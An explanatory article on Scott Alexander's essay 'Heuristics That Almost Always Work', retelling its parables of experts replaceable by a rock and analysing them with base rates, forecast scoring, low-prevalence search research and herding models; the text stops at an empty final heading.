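# Heuristics That Almost Always Work: Scott Alexander's parables of experts who could be replaced by a rock

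## The essay and its seven stories

"Heuristics That Almost Always Work" is an essay about experts who stop examining each case and give the same answer every time because it is nearly always correct. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who earlier wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published it on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 8 February 2022. Most of the essay consists of seven short satirical stories, each about a person whose work could be done equally well by a rock with the right sentence carved on it. The rest is a brief argument about why such experts exist and what harm they do.

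The Stafforini online bibliography dates the essay to 28 February, which cannot be right. It dates *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, a post about handing out small charitable grants, to 9 February, and in that post Alexander calls the essay "my post from yesterday".

### Six experts and their rocks

In the first story, a security guard works in a pillow shop that attracts a robber perhaps once in a decade or two. Every so often he hears a noise and checks, and it is always the wind. Eventually he stops checking. Ignoring the noises is a heuristic, a rule of thumb he uses instead of examining each case. It works because robberies have a low base rate, meaning the rate at which they happen in general. If he hears one suspicious noise a week and a robber comes once in twenty years, about one noise in a thousand matters. A guard who ignores them all is then right 99.9% of the time,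 which is the figure Alexander gives.

The guard can err by raising a false alarm when he hears only wind, or by missing a real robbery. His rule prevents every false alarm but guarantees that he will miss every robbery. Alexander concludes that the owner could replace him, without loss, with a rock that has "There are no robbers" written on it. The rock represents any fixed answer that ignores the evidence in a particular case.

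The claim that a rock could replace the guard without loss is too strong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Rock is Strong*, the fullest reply to the essay, points out that a guard does more than detect robbers. Thieves know he is there, the insurance company likes having a guard on site, and a stranger who wanders in has to get through a mildly awkward encounter. Even a guard who never looks up from his crossword provides these benefits, which a rock would not. He is worthless only as a detector, but that is enough for Alexander's point, because an owner who thinks somebody is checking the noises is still wrong.

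The stakes are higher in the story of the doctor, who works in primary care and sees patients with sore backs and odd feelings in the stomach. At first she examines them properly, runs some tests, and tells them to take two aspirin and call if they don't improve. They never call, so she drops the tests and most of the examination and keeps the reassurance. A rock with "It's nothing, take two aspirin and wait for it to go away" written on it could now replace her. The aches do go away, but over a career she probably misses two or three patients with cancer or something equally bad. Those patients die, and the rest remember her as a kind doctor who never stuck needles in them.

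Mowshowitz defends her too, arguing that many people visit a doctor to feel looked after and that needless tests do harm. Even if both points are true, the deception still matters, because a patient with an early tumor who hears "it's nothing" from a doctor will reasonably stop looking for the cause. Nobody would stop looking after reading the same words on a rock.

The futurist comments on press releases from technology companies. When they promise flying cars or a world that pays for everything in cryptocurrency, he replies that cars will stay on the ground and people will keep using dollars and Visa cards. He also dismisses predictions of dictatorship or a new age of citizen government. His rock reads "Nothing ever changes or is interesting". He never falls for scams or hype, and in the story his forecasting scores beat everyone else's. Alexander never shows him missing anything, but readers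 can easily think of an invention that did change the world.

The skeptic at first investigated strange claims. She looked into telepathy, Bigfoot and the claims of anti-vaccine campaigners, found nothing in them, and then insulted the people who believed in them. After a hundred such cases she stopped investigating and went straight to the insults. During the Covid pandemic this made her the first to condemn hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, two drugs that some people promoted as treatments, while slower colleagues were still reading the research. For the same reason she condemned fluvoxamine, an antidepressant, which Alexander presents as the one she got wrong. Her rock reads "Your ridiculous-sounding contrarian idea is wrong". Alexander is fond of this rock and tells readers who are easily tempted by strange theories to cherish it. He objects only to people who set themselves up as its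 priests, since anyone can consult the rock directly.

The interviewer hires for a large company and judges candidates only by the prestige of their college and their years of experience. Outside projects and unusual achievements don't impress him. His hires are very good. When he dies, the coroner finds that in place of a brain he had a rock with the words "Hire people from good colleges with lots of experience". He misses gifted applicants with poor résumés, whom another interviewer might have taken a chance on.

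The interviewer's rock differs from the others because it uses evidence, though crudely, sorting candidates by facts about each one. The guard's rock, for example, gives the same answer to every noise. Alexander became more sympathetic to the interviewer's rule almost immediately. In the grants post, he describes having a month or two to answer 656 applications in fields he mostly did not understand, and writes that he now sees why people in that position fall back on an applicant's Harvard degree. He still gives grantmakers a rock of their own, "Fund prestigious people who other prestigious people like", and tells anyone who would only follow it that they have little advantage over existing foundations in judging grants.

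Alexander's last story is about a weatherman who forecasts hurricanes in a port town. Hurricanes are rare, but when one arrives it sinks all the ships, so the town pays its forecasters very well. The weatherman belongs to a secret cult and consults a rock that reads "There won't be a hurricane". Merchants love him because he never makes them cancel a voyage, journalists because he gives clear answers, and politicians because the town prospers. Then a hurricane comes and many people die. He says that even an expert cannot foresee every outlier and that some of his critics have business ties to foreign towns. All his old admirers take his side in an investigation, and he gets his position back.

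### The queen and her volcanologists

The sixth story explains the most. It follows a whole profession over five centuries, while each of the others is about one person who settles into a rule or already has one at the start.

A queen rules a volcanic island. The kingdom's wisest men work out that the volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any given year, whatever happened the year before. Before an eruption, the color of the lava or the smell of the sulfur changes slightly, but only a trained observer can recognize the change, and by the time the signs are obvious it is too late. So the queen founds a society of volcanologists. Some members honestly try to read the signs. The others belong to the Cult of the Rock, and their rock reads "The volcano is not erupting".

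Every so often an honest volcanologist thinks the lava looks odd and tells the queen, who panics and asks everyone else. The other honest volcanologists reply that the question is hard, because the lava always looks odd in some way and eruptions are rare, but this could be the exception. The cultists consult their rock and tell her not to worry. The volcano doesn't erupt. The queen punishes the volcanologist who raised the alarm, grumbles at those who wouldn't commit to an answer, and promotes the cultists.

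This sequence can go wrong without anyone being stupid. At odds of 1 in 1,000 a year, a volcanologist has about a 96% chance of never seeing an eruption in a forty-year career, so nearly every queen who compares her advisers' records will find the cultists ahead. Each round of promotions also gives the cultists more say over how the society works and which methods it respects. In Alexander's story, every adviser is a cultist after five hundred years.

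Then the lava looks strange, and the new queen asks her advisers, who tell her that the volcano is not erupting. When the smell of the sulfur changes, she asks whether they are sure. They check the rock again and say they are. When the earth starts to shake, they examine the rock with magnifying glasses and find the same words. The volcano erupts and everyone on the island dies.

The queen's three questions at the end matter more than the eruption. When the lava first changes color, "it is not erupting" is still a sensible bet, because the lava often looks odd. By the time the ground is shaking, she has three separate pieces of evidence, and each would have made a competent observer more worried. The queen thinks her advisers are reporting on the mountain's current state, but their answer cannot change because they are only repeating what is true in most years.

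### How the stories differ

Alexander tells the seven stories in the same rhythm, which makes them look more alike than they are. When the heuristic fails, everyone on the island dies, while the doctor loses two or three patients. The interviewer's company loses one good employee, whom some other firm will presumably hire. An employer can keep using such a rule indefinitely, but the island's queen can't accept that risk, however good the rule's record.

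The experts also adopt their rules for different reasons. The guard and the doctor adopt theirs gradually and without outside pressure, because checking is tedious and never turns anything up. The volcanologists and the weatherman work for people who reward reassurance, and an honest volcanologist who kept reading the lava would have suffered for it. Telling the guard to pay attention might help, but telling the volcanologists to do so wouldn't help until the queen stopped punishing false alarms, so Mowshowitz puts most of the blame on her.

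False alarms also do harm, some much more than others. The guard loses only a minute when he gets up for nothing. But a commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed that when a nursing home evacuates ahead of a hurricane, some residents will almost surely die who would have lived had they stayed. After only a few such unnecessary evacuations, a reasonable official starts to see why someone would rely on the rock.

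Finally, the alternative to the rock has to be useful. In the queen's story, Alexander stipulates that the signs are real and skilled people can read them. He doesn't say whether the weatherman's rivals, who "would sometimes worry about hurricanes", had any such skill, and they may have been guessing. Mowshowitz argues that if their warnings were no better than chance, merchants cancelled voyages for nothing, and the man with the rock helped the town. Alexander's account allows this reading, which makes the weatherman a much weaker example than the queen.

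### The stated argument

After the stories, Alexander describes the pattern he sees in them. Some exceptions to a reliable rule are so important that people hire experts to spot them. But the rule is very hard to beat, so the experts are tempted to rely on it secretly while claiming to use something subtler. He imagines a forecaster who predicts no hurricane tomorrow and credits a statistical model that accounts for chaos theory, barometric pressure and the price of tea in China.

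Alexander tentatively suggests three causes. The experts may be stupid and lazy. They may fear embarrassment, since getting something wrong by departing from a rule that even a rock could follow is more humiliating than missing a subtle event that everyone else missed too. Or the cause may be selection. False alarms are more common than misses, though less important, so over any reasonable period the people who never raise one look more accurate and get the jobs. This third cause, which doesn't require anyone to have a bad character, is the one at work in the island story.

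He also names two harms. One is that people waste time and money on experts who add nothing to the rule. The other, more original one is false confidence. Someone who already knows that the event is unlikely consults several experts, hears the same from each, and becomes more certain, without realizing that the experts have only repeated the rule.

### Why Alexander says this is not just the black swan

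Readers soon asked whether this was just Nassim Taleb's idea of the "black swan", and Alexander added a note in reply. Taleb, an essayist and former trader, popularized the term with his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. In its prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, he says a black swan has three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people invent explanations afterwards that make it look predictable.

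In his 2018 review of the book, Alexander had already described good records that conceal rare disasters. One example is a bet in sunny California that pays a dollar for every dry day and costs a thousand dollars for every wet one. Someone who takes the bet looks clever for months. In another example, two drugs cure the same disease, but one gives half its patients a mild headache and the other kills one in ten thousand. He thought many doctors who tried both would settle on the second, because their patients seemed happier on it.

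Alexander grants in a note that black swans are great examples of what he means, but he draws two distinctions. First, some of the rules have nothing to do with extreme events. A high school dropout who outperforms a graduate of a top college is an exception to the interviewer's rule, but hardly a black swan. Second, beyond the point that rare events sometimes happen, he argues that when experts use a rule and present the result as expertise, other people predictably come to trust the rule more than they should.

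Both distinctions hold up, and the volcano story suggests a third. The island's wise men know the rate of eruptions, so by Taleb's definition an eruption is not a black swan for them. But Taleb adds that the label depends on the observer, and that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. By that standard, the eruption may well be a black swan for the last queen, because over five centuries the island's advisers have lost the knowledge that would have warned her. As one commenter put it, the experts in these stories turn known unknowns into unknown unknowns.

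Taleb and Alexander agree about rewards. Taleb's *Learning to Expect the Unexpected* (2004), an article about the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks, argued that institutions find it hard to reward anyone for preventing a disaster and that job assessments favor whatever is easy to measure. The queen's promotions in Alexander's story are an example. The two writers disagree about the remedy. Taleb thinks black swans are unpredictable and advises people to arrange their affairs to survive them, while Alexander's island needed someone who could still tell from the lava whether an eruption was coming.

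### What the essay does not recommend

After seven stories about complacent experts, Alexander ends with a list of similar rules, among them that a new drug won't work, that a dark horse candidate won't win and that a potential threat won't destroy the world. He says that all of them are almost always true, but objects that they tempt people to be more certain than they should be. He does not encourage readers to bet on the exceptions. The next day, in the grants post, he was blunter, calling attempts to beat such rules "a dangerous game" and warning that most fail.

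Alexander applied the label in the same spirit three weeks later, after Russia invaded Ukraine. In a passage dated 1 March 2022 and preserved by Scene Wiki, an archive of the blog, he discusses left-wing commentators who had refused to believe American intelligence officials' warnings about Russia. He concedes that they had "great heuristics", because the agencies had been badly wrong many times. Their mistake was to judge the warnings by that record alone when, this time, the officials had a point.

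## How "it won't happen" earns a near-perfect record

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with an honest volcanologist set beside the rock. The example is a constructed one, and only the eruption rate of 1 in 1,000 a year comes from Alexander. Suppose the volcanologist gives the queen one verdict a year. He raises the alarm in 90% of the years when the volcano is about to erupt, and raises it by mistake in 2% of the quiet ones. Over 100,000 years, ignoring the awkward fact that the first missed eruption kills everybody, his record would on average look like this:

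| | Eruption | Quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| He raises the alarm | 90 | 1,998 |
| He stays silent | 10 | 97,902 |

He catches nine eruptions in ten, but he makes 2,008 mistakes in total and is right in 98.0% of years. The rock misses every eruption, yet it makes only 100 mistakes and is right in 99.9% of years.

Quiet years outnumber eruptions by 999 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces far more errors than the rock makes by missing every eruption. To match the rock's accuracy while catching 90% of eruptions, the volcanologist could raise only about one false alarm every 1,100 years.

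Yet his alarms are informative. Of the 2,088 he raises, 90 precede an eruption, so an alarm raises the chance of an eruption from 0.1% to 4.3%. An alarm is 45 times as likely in an eruption year as in a quiet one, which is called a likelihood ratio of 45. His silence lowers the chance from 0.1% to about 0.01%, while the rock's answer leaves it unchanged.

### Sergeant Finley's tornadoes

Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884. That spring John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions favored tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. He then published the percentage of his forecasts that had come true, which was generally above 95%.

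*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the counts from Finley's tornado forecasts. Finley predicted a tornado in 100 of his 2,803 forecasts and was right 28 times. He predicted no tornado in the other 2,703 and was right 2,680 times, missing 23 tornadoes. In total, 2,708 of his forecasts were correct, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley's paper, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could have scored 98.2% by predicting "no tornado" every time. Gilbert found a "serious fallacy" in treating the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult.

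Finley could also have raised his accuracy by discarding warnings at random. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates that if Finley had flipped a coin before each tornado warning and withdrawn about half of them, he would have caught 14 tornadoes instead of 28, but his accuracy would have risen to 97.4%.

Gilbert proposed a different measure. He ignored the thousands of occasions when no tornado was forecast and none came, and calculated the share of the rest that were hits, which was 28 out of 123. He then subtracted the hits expected by chance, about two for 100 random warnings, from both the numerator and the denominator, which gives 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce offered another measure the same year. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (55%) and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which Finley had warned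 of one (2.6%), which gives 0.52. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero on either measure.

| | Finley | Always "no tornado" | Volcanologist | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 96.6% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| Gilbert's measure | 0.22 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Peirce's measure | 0.52 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |

Both measures rate the honest volcanologist above the rock, but they differ widely on how good he is. Gilbert compared false alarms with hits, and the volcanologist has 22 false alarms for each eruption he catches. Peirce compared false alarms with all the quiet years, and the volcanologist raises one in only 2% of those. Choosing between the measures therefore means deciding how much false alarms matter, which can't be determined from the counts. No single number ever replaced plain accuracy. Meteorologists still use both measures, often under names given by people who later rediscovered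 them. Murphy reports that the climatologist Wladimir Köppen thought the search for one perfect number almost as hopeless as putting a figure on the worth of a person or a nation.

Finley could tell when a tornado was more likely, which a rock can't do. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and fewer than 1% of his all-clears. But Stephenson separates skill from value, and notes that Finley's real skill doesn't show that anybody gained by using the forecasts. That depends on what people could do with a warning and what it cost them.

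### What an alarm is worth

When the volcanologist raises the alarm, the chance of an eruption is 4.3%, so about 96% of evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary. If evacuating would prevent all the harm from an eruption, it is still worthwhile when that harm is more than about 23 times the harm of evacuating (1 divided by 4.3%).

If an eruption does as much harm as 1,000 evacuations, people who trust the rock suffer the equivalent of 1,000 evacuations in an average thousand years. People who trust the volcanologist go through about 21 evacuations and suffer the equivalent of another 100 or so from the eruptions he misses, about 121 in total. They are far better off, even though he is wrong twenty times as often as the rock.

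His advice is useful only if an eruption would do between 23 and about 9,800 times as much harm as an evacuation. Below that range, the islanders should ignore his alarms and rely on the rock. Above it, they should leave the island for good, because even the years when he raises no alarm are too dangerous. Plain accuracy doesn't measure how much harm each error does, so it is most misleading about tail risk, the risk from events that are very unlikely and very harmful.

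This point is also old. Murphy quotes an 1890 paper by Nichols, who held that the wisdom of a warning depends on "not simply the likelihood of the event but its relative importance". Nichols thought a probability too low to justify an ordinary rain forecast might justify a tornado warning.

The same arithmetic supports Mowshowitz's defense of the weatherman. He supposes that the chance of a hurricane is only 2% even when the rival forecasters warn of one, and that this is too low to justify keeping ships in port. At 2%, cancelling makes sense only if a hurricane would cost more than 50 times as much as the cancelled voyages. At 20%, which he concedes would change the verdict, the threshold drops to 5 times. Without the probability and the relative costs, the story can't show that the weatherman was wrong to say no.

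It does show that he gives everyone the same flat answer. A merchant with one uninsured ship and a merchant with thirty insured ones have different thresholds for acting, and a forecast of "2% this week" would let each of them decide. Mowshowitz doubts that people use such numbers sensibly, and notes that air travelers spent a decade taking off their shoes after a single attempted shoe bombing. A town that would panic at 2% could be worse off for hearing the number. That is a good reason to withhold a particular warning from a particular town, but the harm has to be shown case by case, which a weatherman who never looks at the sky can't do.

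### Scoring probabilities

A yes-or-no verdict leaves out most of what the volcanologist knows. Suppose he instead tells the queen that the chance of an eruption is 4.3% in alarm years and 0.01% in other years. The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with an eruption counted as 1 and a quiet year as 0. Lower scores are better. In the long run, a forecaster who always says "never" scores 0.001, one who states the base rate of 0.1% every year scores 0.000999, and the volcanologist scores about 0.00096.

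The Brier score does put the three in the right order, but the differences are tiny and take a very long time to appear. Until the volcano erupts, "never" has a perfect score of zero and the volcanologist is behind, because each false alarm counts slightly against him. The chance of at least one eruption in 500 years is 39%. In the other 61% of cases, the rock would still have the better score after five centuries, and a queen who promotes by results would still choose it over the volcanologist.

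The logarithmic score is harsher. It penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If a volcano erupts, a forecaster who gave the eruption a 4.3% chance gets a penalty of 3.1 (using natural logarithms), and one who gave it 0.1% gets 6.9. One who gave it zero gets an infinite penalty, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterward. This score also separates the honest forecasters more clearly. The volcanologist's long-run penalty is about 40% lower than that of the person who always states the base rate, while his Brier score is only about 4% lower.

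Even so, the logarithmic score can't expose a forecast of "never" until the first eruption, which is too late for the island. It also doesn't catch a slightly more careful cultist. Mowshowitz remarks that the guard's rock should really read "it is 99.9% to not be robbers". A volcanologist with a rock like that would keep a respectable record under any scoring rule without ever looking at the lava.

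Mowshowitz argues that the futurist could not have the best forecasting scores, contrary to the story. If he gives every possible upheaval a probability near zero, the first one to happen ruins his record. This is true of the logarithmic score but less true of the Brier score, where the worst possible result on one question is 1. Under the Brier score, his problem is that contests seldom ask only about thousand-to-one events. If one question in ten comes out "yes", a futurist who always says "never" scores 0.10, and a rock with "10%" written on it beats him with 0.09.

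"Nothing ever changes" is also hard to turn into specific predictions. Mowshowitz asks what odds the futurist would have given on Hungary's slide towards dictatorship, or on a mob attacking the US Congress. Whether a noise in a pillow shop is a robber has a clear answer, but deciding what counts as nothing changing takes judgment. He still thinks the rock is useful, and imagines the best superforecaster (someone with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) keeping it on their desk as a warning against getting carried away.

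### The skeptic and fluvoxamine

Alexander gives the skeptic the same success rate as the guard and the doctor, 99.9%. Mowshowitz thinks this is far too high for contested claims. At that rate, a skeptic who published two columns a week would make about one mistake every ten years. She could manage that if she wrote only about perpetual motion machines and Bigfoot. But she also attacks proposed treatments for a new disease, and nothing in physics prevents those from working. Mowshowitz isn't sure she would reach even 90%.

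He is right that her success rate depends on which claims she chooses to attack. It also depends on who judges whether she was right, as her one acknowledged mistake shows. Fluvoxamine looked promising when the essay appeared in February 2022. In TOGETHER, the largest trial, 79 of the 741 Covid patients who took it went on to need prolonged emergency care or a hospital transfer, compared with 119 of the 756 who took a placebo. *Fluvoxamine for the Early Treatment of COVID-19*, a meta-analysis of TOGETHER and two smaller trials, listed three more trials as still under way.

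Later results were disappointing. *Randomized Trial of Metformin, Ivermectin, and Fluvoxamine for Covid-19* (COVID-OUT Trial Team, 2022) counted patients who developed low blood oxygen, visited an emergency department, entered hospital or died. The odds of any of these were 0.94 times as high with fluvoxamine as with placebo, with a margin of error from 0.66 to 1.36. The trial therefore found no benefit but could not exclude a moderate one.

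An American trial, ACTIV-6, tested two doses of fluvoxamine, and neither sped recovery. Stewart, Rebolledo, Mourad and colleagues (2023) found in *Higher-Dose Fluvoxamine and Time to Sustained Recovery in Outpatients With COVID-19* that patients took a median of 10 days to recover on either the higher dose or placebo. Fourteen patients on the drug needed urgent or hospital care, compared with 21 on placebo. The difference favors fluvoxamine, but too few patients needed care for it to be conclusive.

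Hosseini, Pablo and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of oral and inhaled repurposed and antiviral pharmaceutical treatments*, reviewed 124 trials of Covid treatments outside hospital and found no consistent benefit from fluvoxamine, ivermectin or hydroxychloroquine. But *The efficacy and safety of fluvoxamine in patients with COVID-19*, another meta-analysis, found that fluvoxamine reduced deterioration and hospital admissions, especially at 200 mg a day or more. Bonnet (2025), in *Not only the main streams, but also the tributaries supply the landscape*, expects the certainty of the evidence to stay low, partly because no company stands to profit from a large trial of an old drug.

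On present evidence, the column that Alexander counts as the skeptic's error may have been right, or close to it. That doesn't vindicate her method, because she condemned the drug as viciously as she had condemned ivermectin, without reading the best large trial at the time, which supported the drug. But it weakens the essay's only example of her rule failing, and it shows how little "99.9%" can mean in a field where the answers are still changing years later.

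### How many patients does the doctor fail?

The doctor's figure has a different fault: it contradicts her story. Mowshowitz calculates that two patients an hour, eight hours a day, five days a week and fifty weeks a year for forty years comes to 160,000 visits. Alexander says she misses two or three serious illnesses in that time. Mowshowitz takes three, assumes one of those patients would have died anyway, and arrives at one preventable death per 80,000 visits. He concludes that she is an excellent doctor, since testing everybody would cause a great deal of fear and needless treatment to save two people.

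But nobody proposes testing everybody. The doctor used to examine her patients and test only some of them, so the results depend on how well her examinations picked out the sick. Suppose she was as accurate as the volcanologist, catching 90% of serious cases and wrongly flagging 2% of healthy patients. Over her career, she would then send about 3,200 healthy people for tests and save one or two lives, which is nearly 1,800 needless referrals for each life saved. Mowshowitz might still be right, depending on how unpleasant and risky the tests are.

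But if her rule is right 99.9% of the time, she misses 160 serious illnesses, not three. The same examination would catch 144 of them for the same 3,200 needless referrals, or about 22 for each illness caught. Few patients would then call her excellent. Alexander gives both figures, and how good a doctor she seems depends on which one the reader believes.

### Right per year, or right per glance?

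A former lifeguard commenting on Mowshowitz's post described the same problem with 99.9% accuracy. Lifeguards scan the pool every 15 to 30 seconds, and he estimated from the rescues he remembered that someone was drowning in roughly 1 in 100,000 scans. He and his fellow lifeguards, many of them teenagers, made a few rescues each summer, and no one drowned. He wrote that a lifeguard who was right only 99.999% of the time would have let at least one child die.

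A lifeguard who checks the water every 30 seconds makes 1,000 checks in a little over eight hours. At 99.9% accuracy, the lifeguard would make about one serious mistake every working day. A security guard who hears one suspicious noise a week takes about twenty years to make 1,000 judgments, and the queen's volcanologists, who answer once a year, take 1,000 years.

The percentage therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what it counts. If the queen asked for a verdict every morning, the rock would be right on about 99.9997% of days, though the volcano would be just as dangerous. The volcanologist's false-alarm rate also depends on the unit. If he raised a false alarm in 2% of quiet years, the queen would evacuate the island needlessly about once in fifty years, but if he did so on 2% of quiet days, she would evacuate it about seven times a year.

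## How experts come to repeat the rule, and what their agreement is worth

Alexander suggested that experts come to repeat the rule through laziness, fear of embarrassment and selection, but he offered no evidence. Psychologists have plenty of evidence on laziness, and it suggests that calling the experts lazy is unfair.

### Rare things are easy to miss

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images in a simulated airport baggage screening task. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* repeats these figures and lists later experiments that found the same effect with road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

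Even rarer targets are harder to spot. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, which is about as rare as an eruption on Alexander's island.

Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 test mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the mammograms over nine months to keep cancer down to about 1% of what the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session and missed 12%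 of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

Cancer was more common in the laboratory than in the clinic, and a false alarm in the laboratory would frighten no patient, so the radiologists had less reason to hold back. Evans and colleagues accept that the comparison is imperfect, but argue that, if anything, people should try harder when the patients seem real. Alexander's guard decides to stop checking, but the radiologists kept looking and caught 70% of the cancers in the clinic, though they missed more there than in the laboratory.

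*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed much more convincing before they answered "present", but they did not reliably get worse at telling targets from other things, so poor eyesight probably doesn't explain their misses. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. The true shift in how much convincing searchers needed may be smaller than the average, because the smaller studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results.

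Some of this caution is sensible. If a searcher considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, and the share of cases containing a target drops from 50% to 1%, they should demand evidence 99 times as strong before answering "present". The caution becomes a fault when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm and the searcher doesn't allow for that.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when searchers learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, they mostly learn that "absent" was correct. The guard gets the same kind of feedback each time he gets up to check and finds only the wind.

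He may also be thinking about his crossword. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls, and asked after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. To the researchers' surprise, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of their analyses. But the statistical models that left out a direct effect of rarity usually did only slightly better than models that included one, so Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably has some effect of its own.

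### Wrong alone or wrong together

An expert who does notice something may still keep quiet. Alexander's guess about embarrassment resembles a model that the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published in 1990. In their model, managers are either smart or dumb, and nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. Smart managers all receive the same real information about an investment, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Dumb managers receive noise, so their choices differ. If two managers fail together, their employer can suppose that both were smart but had misleading information, while a manager who fails alone looks dumb.

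Some invented numbers show how strong this can be. Suppose half of all advisers are good, and an employer consults two. Good advisers all get the same reading, which is right 80% of the time, while each poor adviser in effect flips a coin. The two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, and the employer assumes that both advisers say what they really think. If both are wrong, the employer would judge that each has a 46% chance of being good, compared with 13% for an adviser who is wrong alone.

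Suppose an adviser's reading contradicts what a colleague has just told the employer. The two are equally likely to be right, but the adviser can expect to be rated 56% likely to be a good adviser if he copies the colleague, and only 33% if he reports his own reading. So he copies the colleague, and the employer learns nothing by asking him.

This result depends on good advisers making the same mistakes as each other. If their errors were unrelated, an adviser who was wrong could not use the others' mistakes as an excuse. The adviser in the model would also copy an alarm as readily as a reassurance. On the island, the base rate makes "no" the safe answer, because everyone knows it is the usual one.

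### One false alarm ends a career

Selection is the easiest of the three causes to quantify. Suppose the queen dismisses a volcanologist after a single false alarm. An honest one, who raises a false alarm in 2% of years, has about a 55% chance of keeping the job for thirty years (0.98³⁰). One who, like the rock, always says the volcano won't erupt keeps the job unless it does, which gives him a 97% chance.

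Suppose honest volcanologists and cultists start in equal numbers, and the survivors of each generation train successors like themselves. Without an eruption, the honest share falls to 35% after thirty years, 14% after ninety and under 5% after 150. After the five hundred years in Alexander's parable, about one volcanologist in 24,000 is honest, so he barely exaggerates in making every adviser a cultist.

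But this happens only if the survivors choose the recruits. If the queen hired equal numbers of both kinds in each generation, the honest share would fall to 35% and then recover. Mowshowitz describes how the survivors might take over hiring. In his retelling, the honest volcanologists run experiments while their rivals fight political battles and spend more and more of the budget on parties.

He also imagines a compromise faction of volcanologists who keep studying the volcano but warn the queen only when the chance of an eruption reaches 10%, 25% or 50%. One alarming sign puts the chance at only 4.3%, so they would keep quiet. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 67%, and they would warn her. The queen couldn't tell them from cultists in nearly every year. They still lose out to their rivals, who spend the time on getting promoted instead of studying the volcano.

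### What a second opinion is worth

The queen would naturally protect herself by asking more than one expert. An honest volcanologist says "no" in 98% of quiet years and in 10% of eruption years, so his "no" has a likelihood ratio of 9.8 in favor of a quiet year. Before she asks anyone, the odds against an eruption are 999 to 1. Each honest and independent "no" multiplies those odds by 9.8, while a rock-reader's "no" doesn't change them.

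| Who says "no" | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 1 | 99.9% |
| One honest expert | 9.8 | 99.99% |
| Two honest, independent experts | 96 | 99.999% |
| Two rock-readers | 1 | 99.9% |
| One expert, when half of all experts are rock-readers | 1.8 | 99.94% |

In Alexander's illustration, a listener consults several experts and goes from 99.9% to 99.999% confident that there is no danger. Two honest experts would justify that increase. But if the experts all just repeated the rock's rule, the listener now thinks the danger is about a hundredth as likely as it really is.

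False reassurance can also cancel out good evidence. Suppose the queen herself notices a change in the sulfur that makes an eruption ten times as likely. If she then hears a single "no" that she wrongly believes to be honest, her estimate of the risk returns to almost exactly what it was before she noticed the change.

More opinions help if the queen picks her experts independently from a profession that includes both honest experts and cultists. Ten unanimous "no"s would then multiply the odds by about 360. But if she thinks it equally likely that all the profession's members are honest or that all are cultists, no number of unanimous "no"s can double the odds, because cultists would all say "no" whether or not the volcano was about to erupt.

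Even honest experts are seldom fully independent. If two volcanologists examine the same lava using the same textbook, the second prediction of no eruption adds less evidence than the first.

### A shared rule is not a cascade

Alexander calls this false consensus an "information cascade", but the term fits only loosely. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see what earlier people chose but not what they knew. Once the first few agree, the next person may do best to follow them even against his own evidence, and later choices then add no information. Alexander's cultists don't need to copy each other or even meet, since each can read the same rock, and the queen mistakenly counts the same base rate several times.

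An employer can stop a cascade by having experts write down their opinions before they hear anyone else's. This doesn't help when the experts all follow the same rule, because three cultists writing separately would all still answer "no".

Alexander described a true cascade the next day, in his Astral Codex Ten post on grants. If he funded a team because it had good credentials and two other grantmakers approved of it, the team could tell the next funder that three grantmakers approved. Some applicants asked him for whatever he could spare, just so they could show a much richer funder that he had backed them.

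In the same post, he reported that the five people who assessed biology proposals for him gave ratings that correlated with each other at 0.55, while his own uninformed guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. This made him more confident that they were picking up something real. But five people who all distrusted computer-simulated drug discovery might have agreed just as well. Their detailed comments were better evidence, because some contained knowledge that a rock could not have supplied. One assessor warned of a side effect involving an obscure immune cell, and knew of a little-known laboratory in Kazakhstan that had already investigated one of the problems.

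### Mowshowitz on who is to blame

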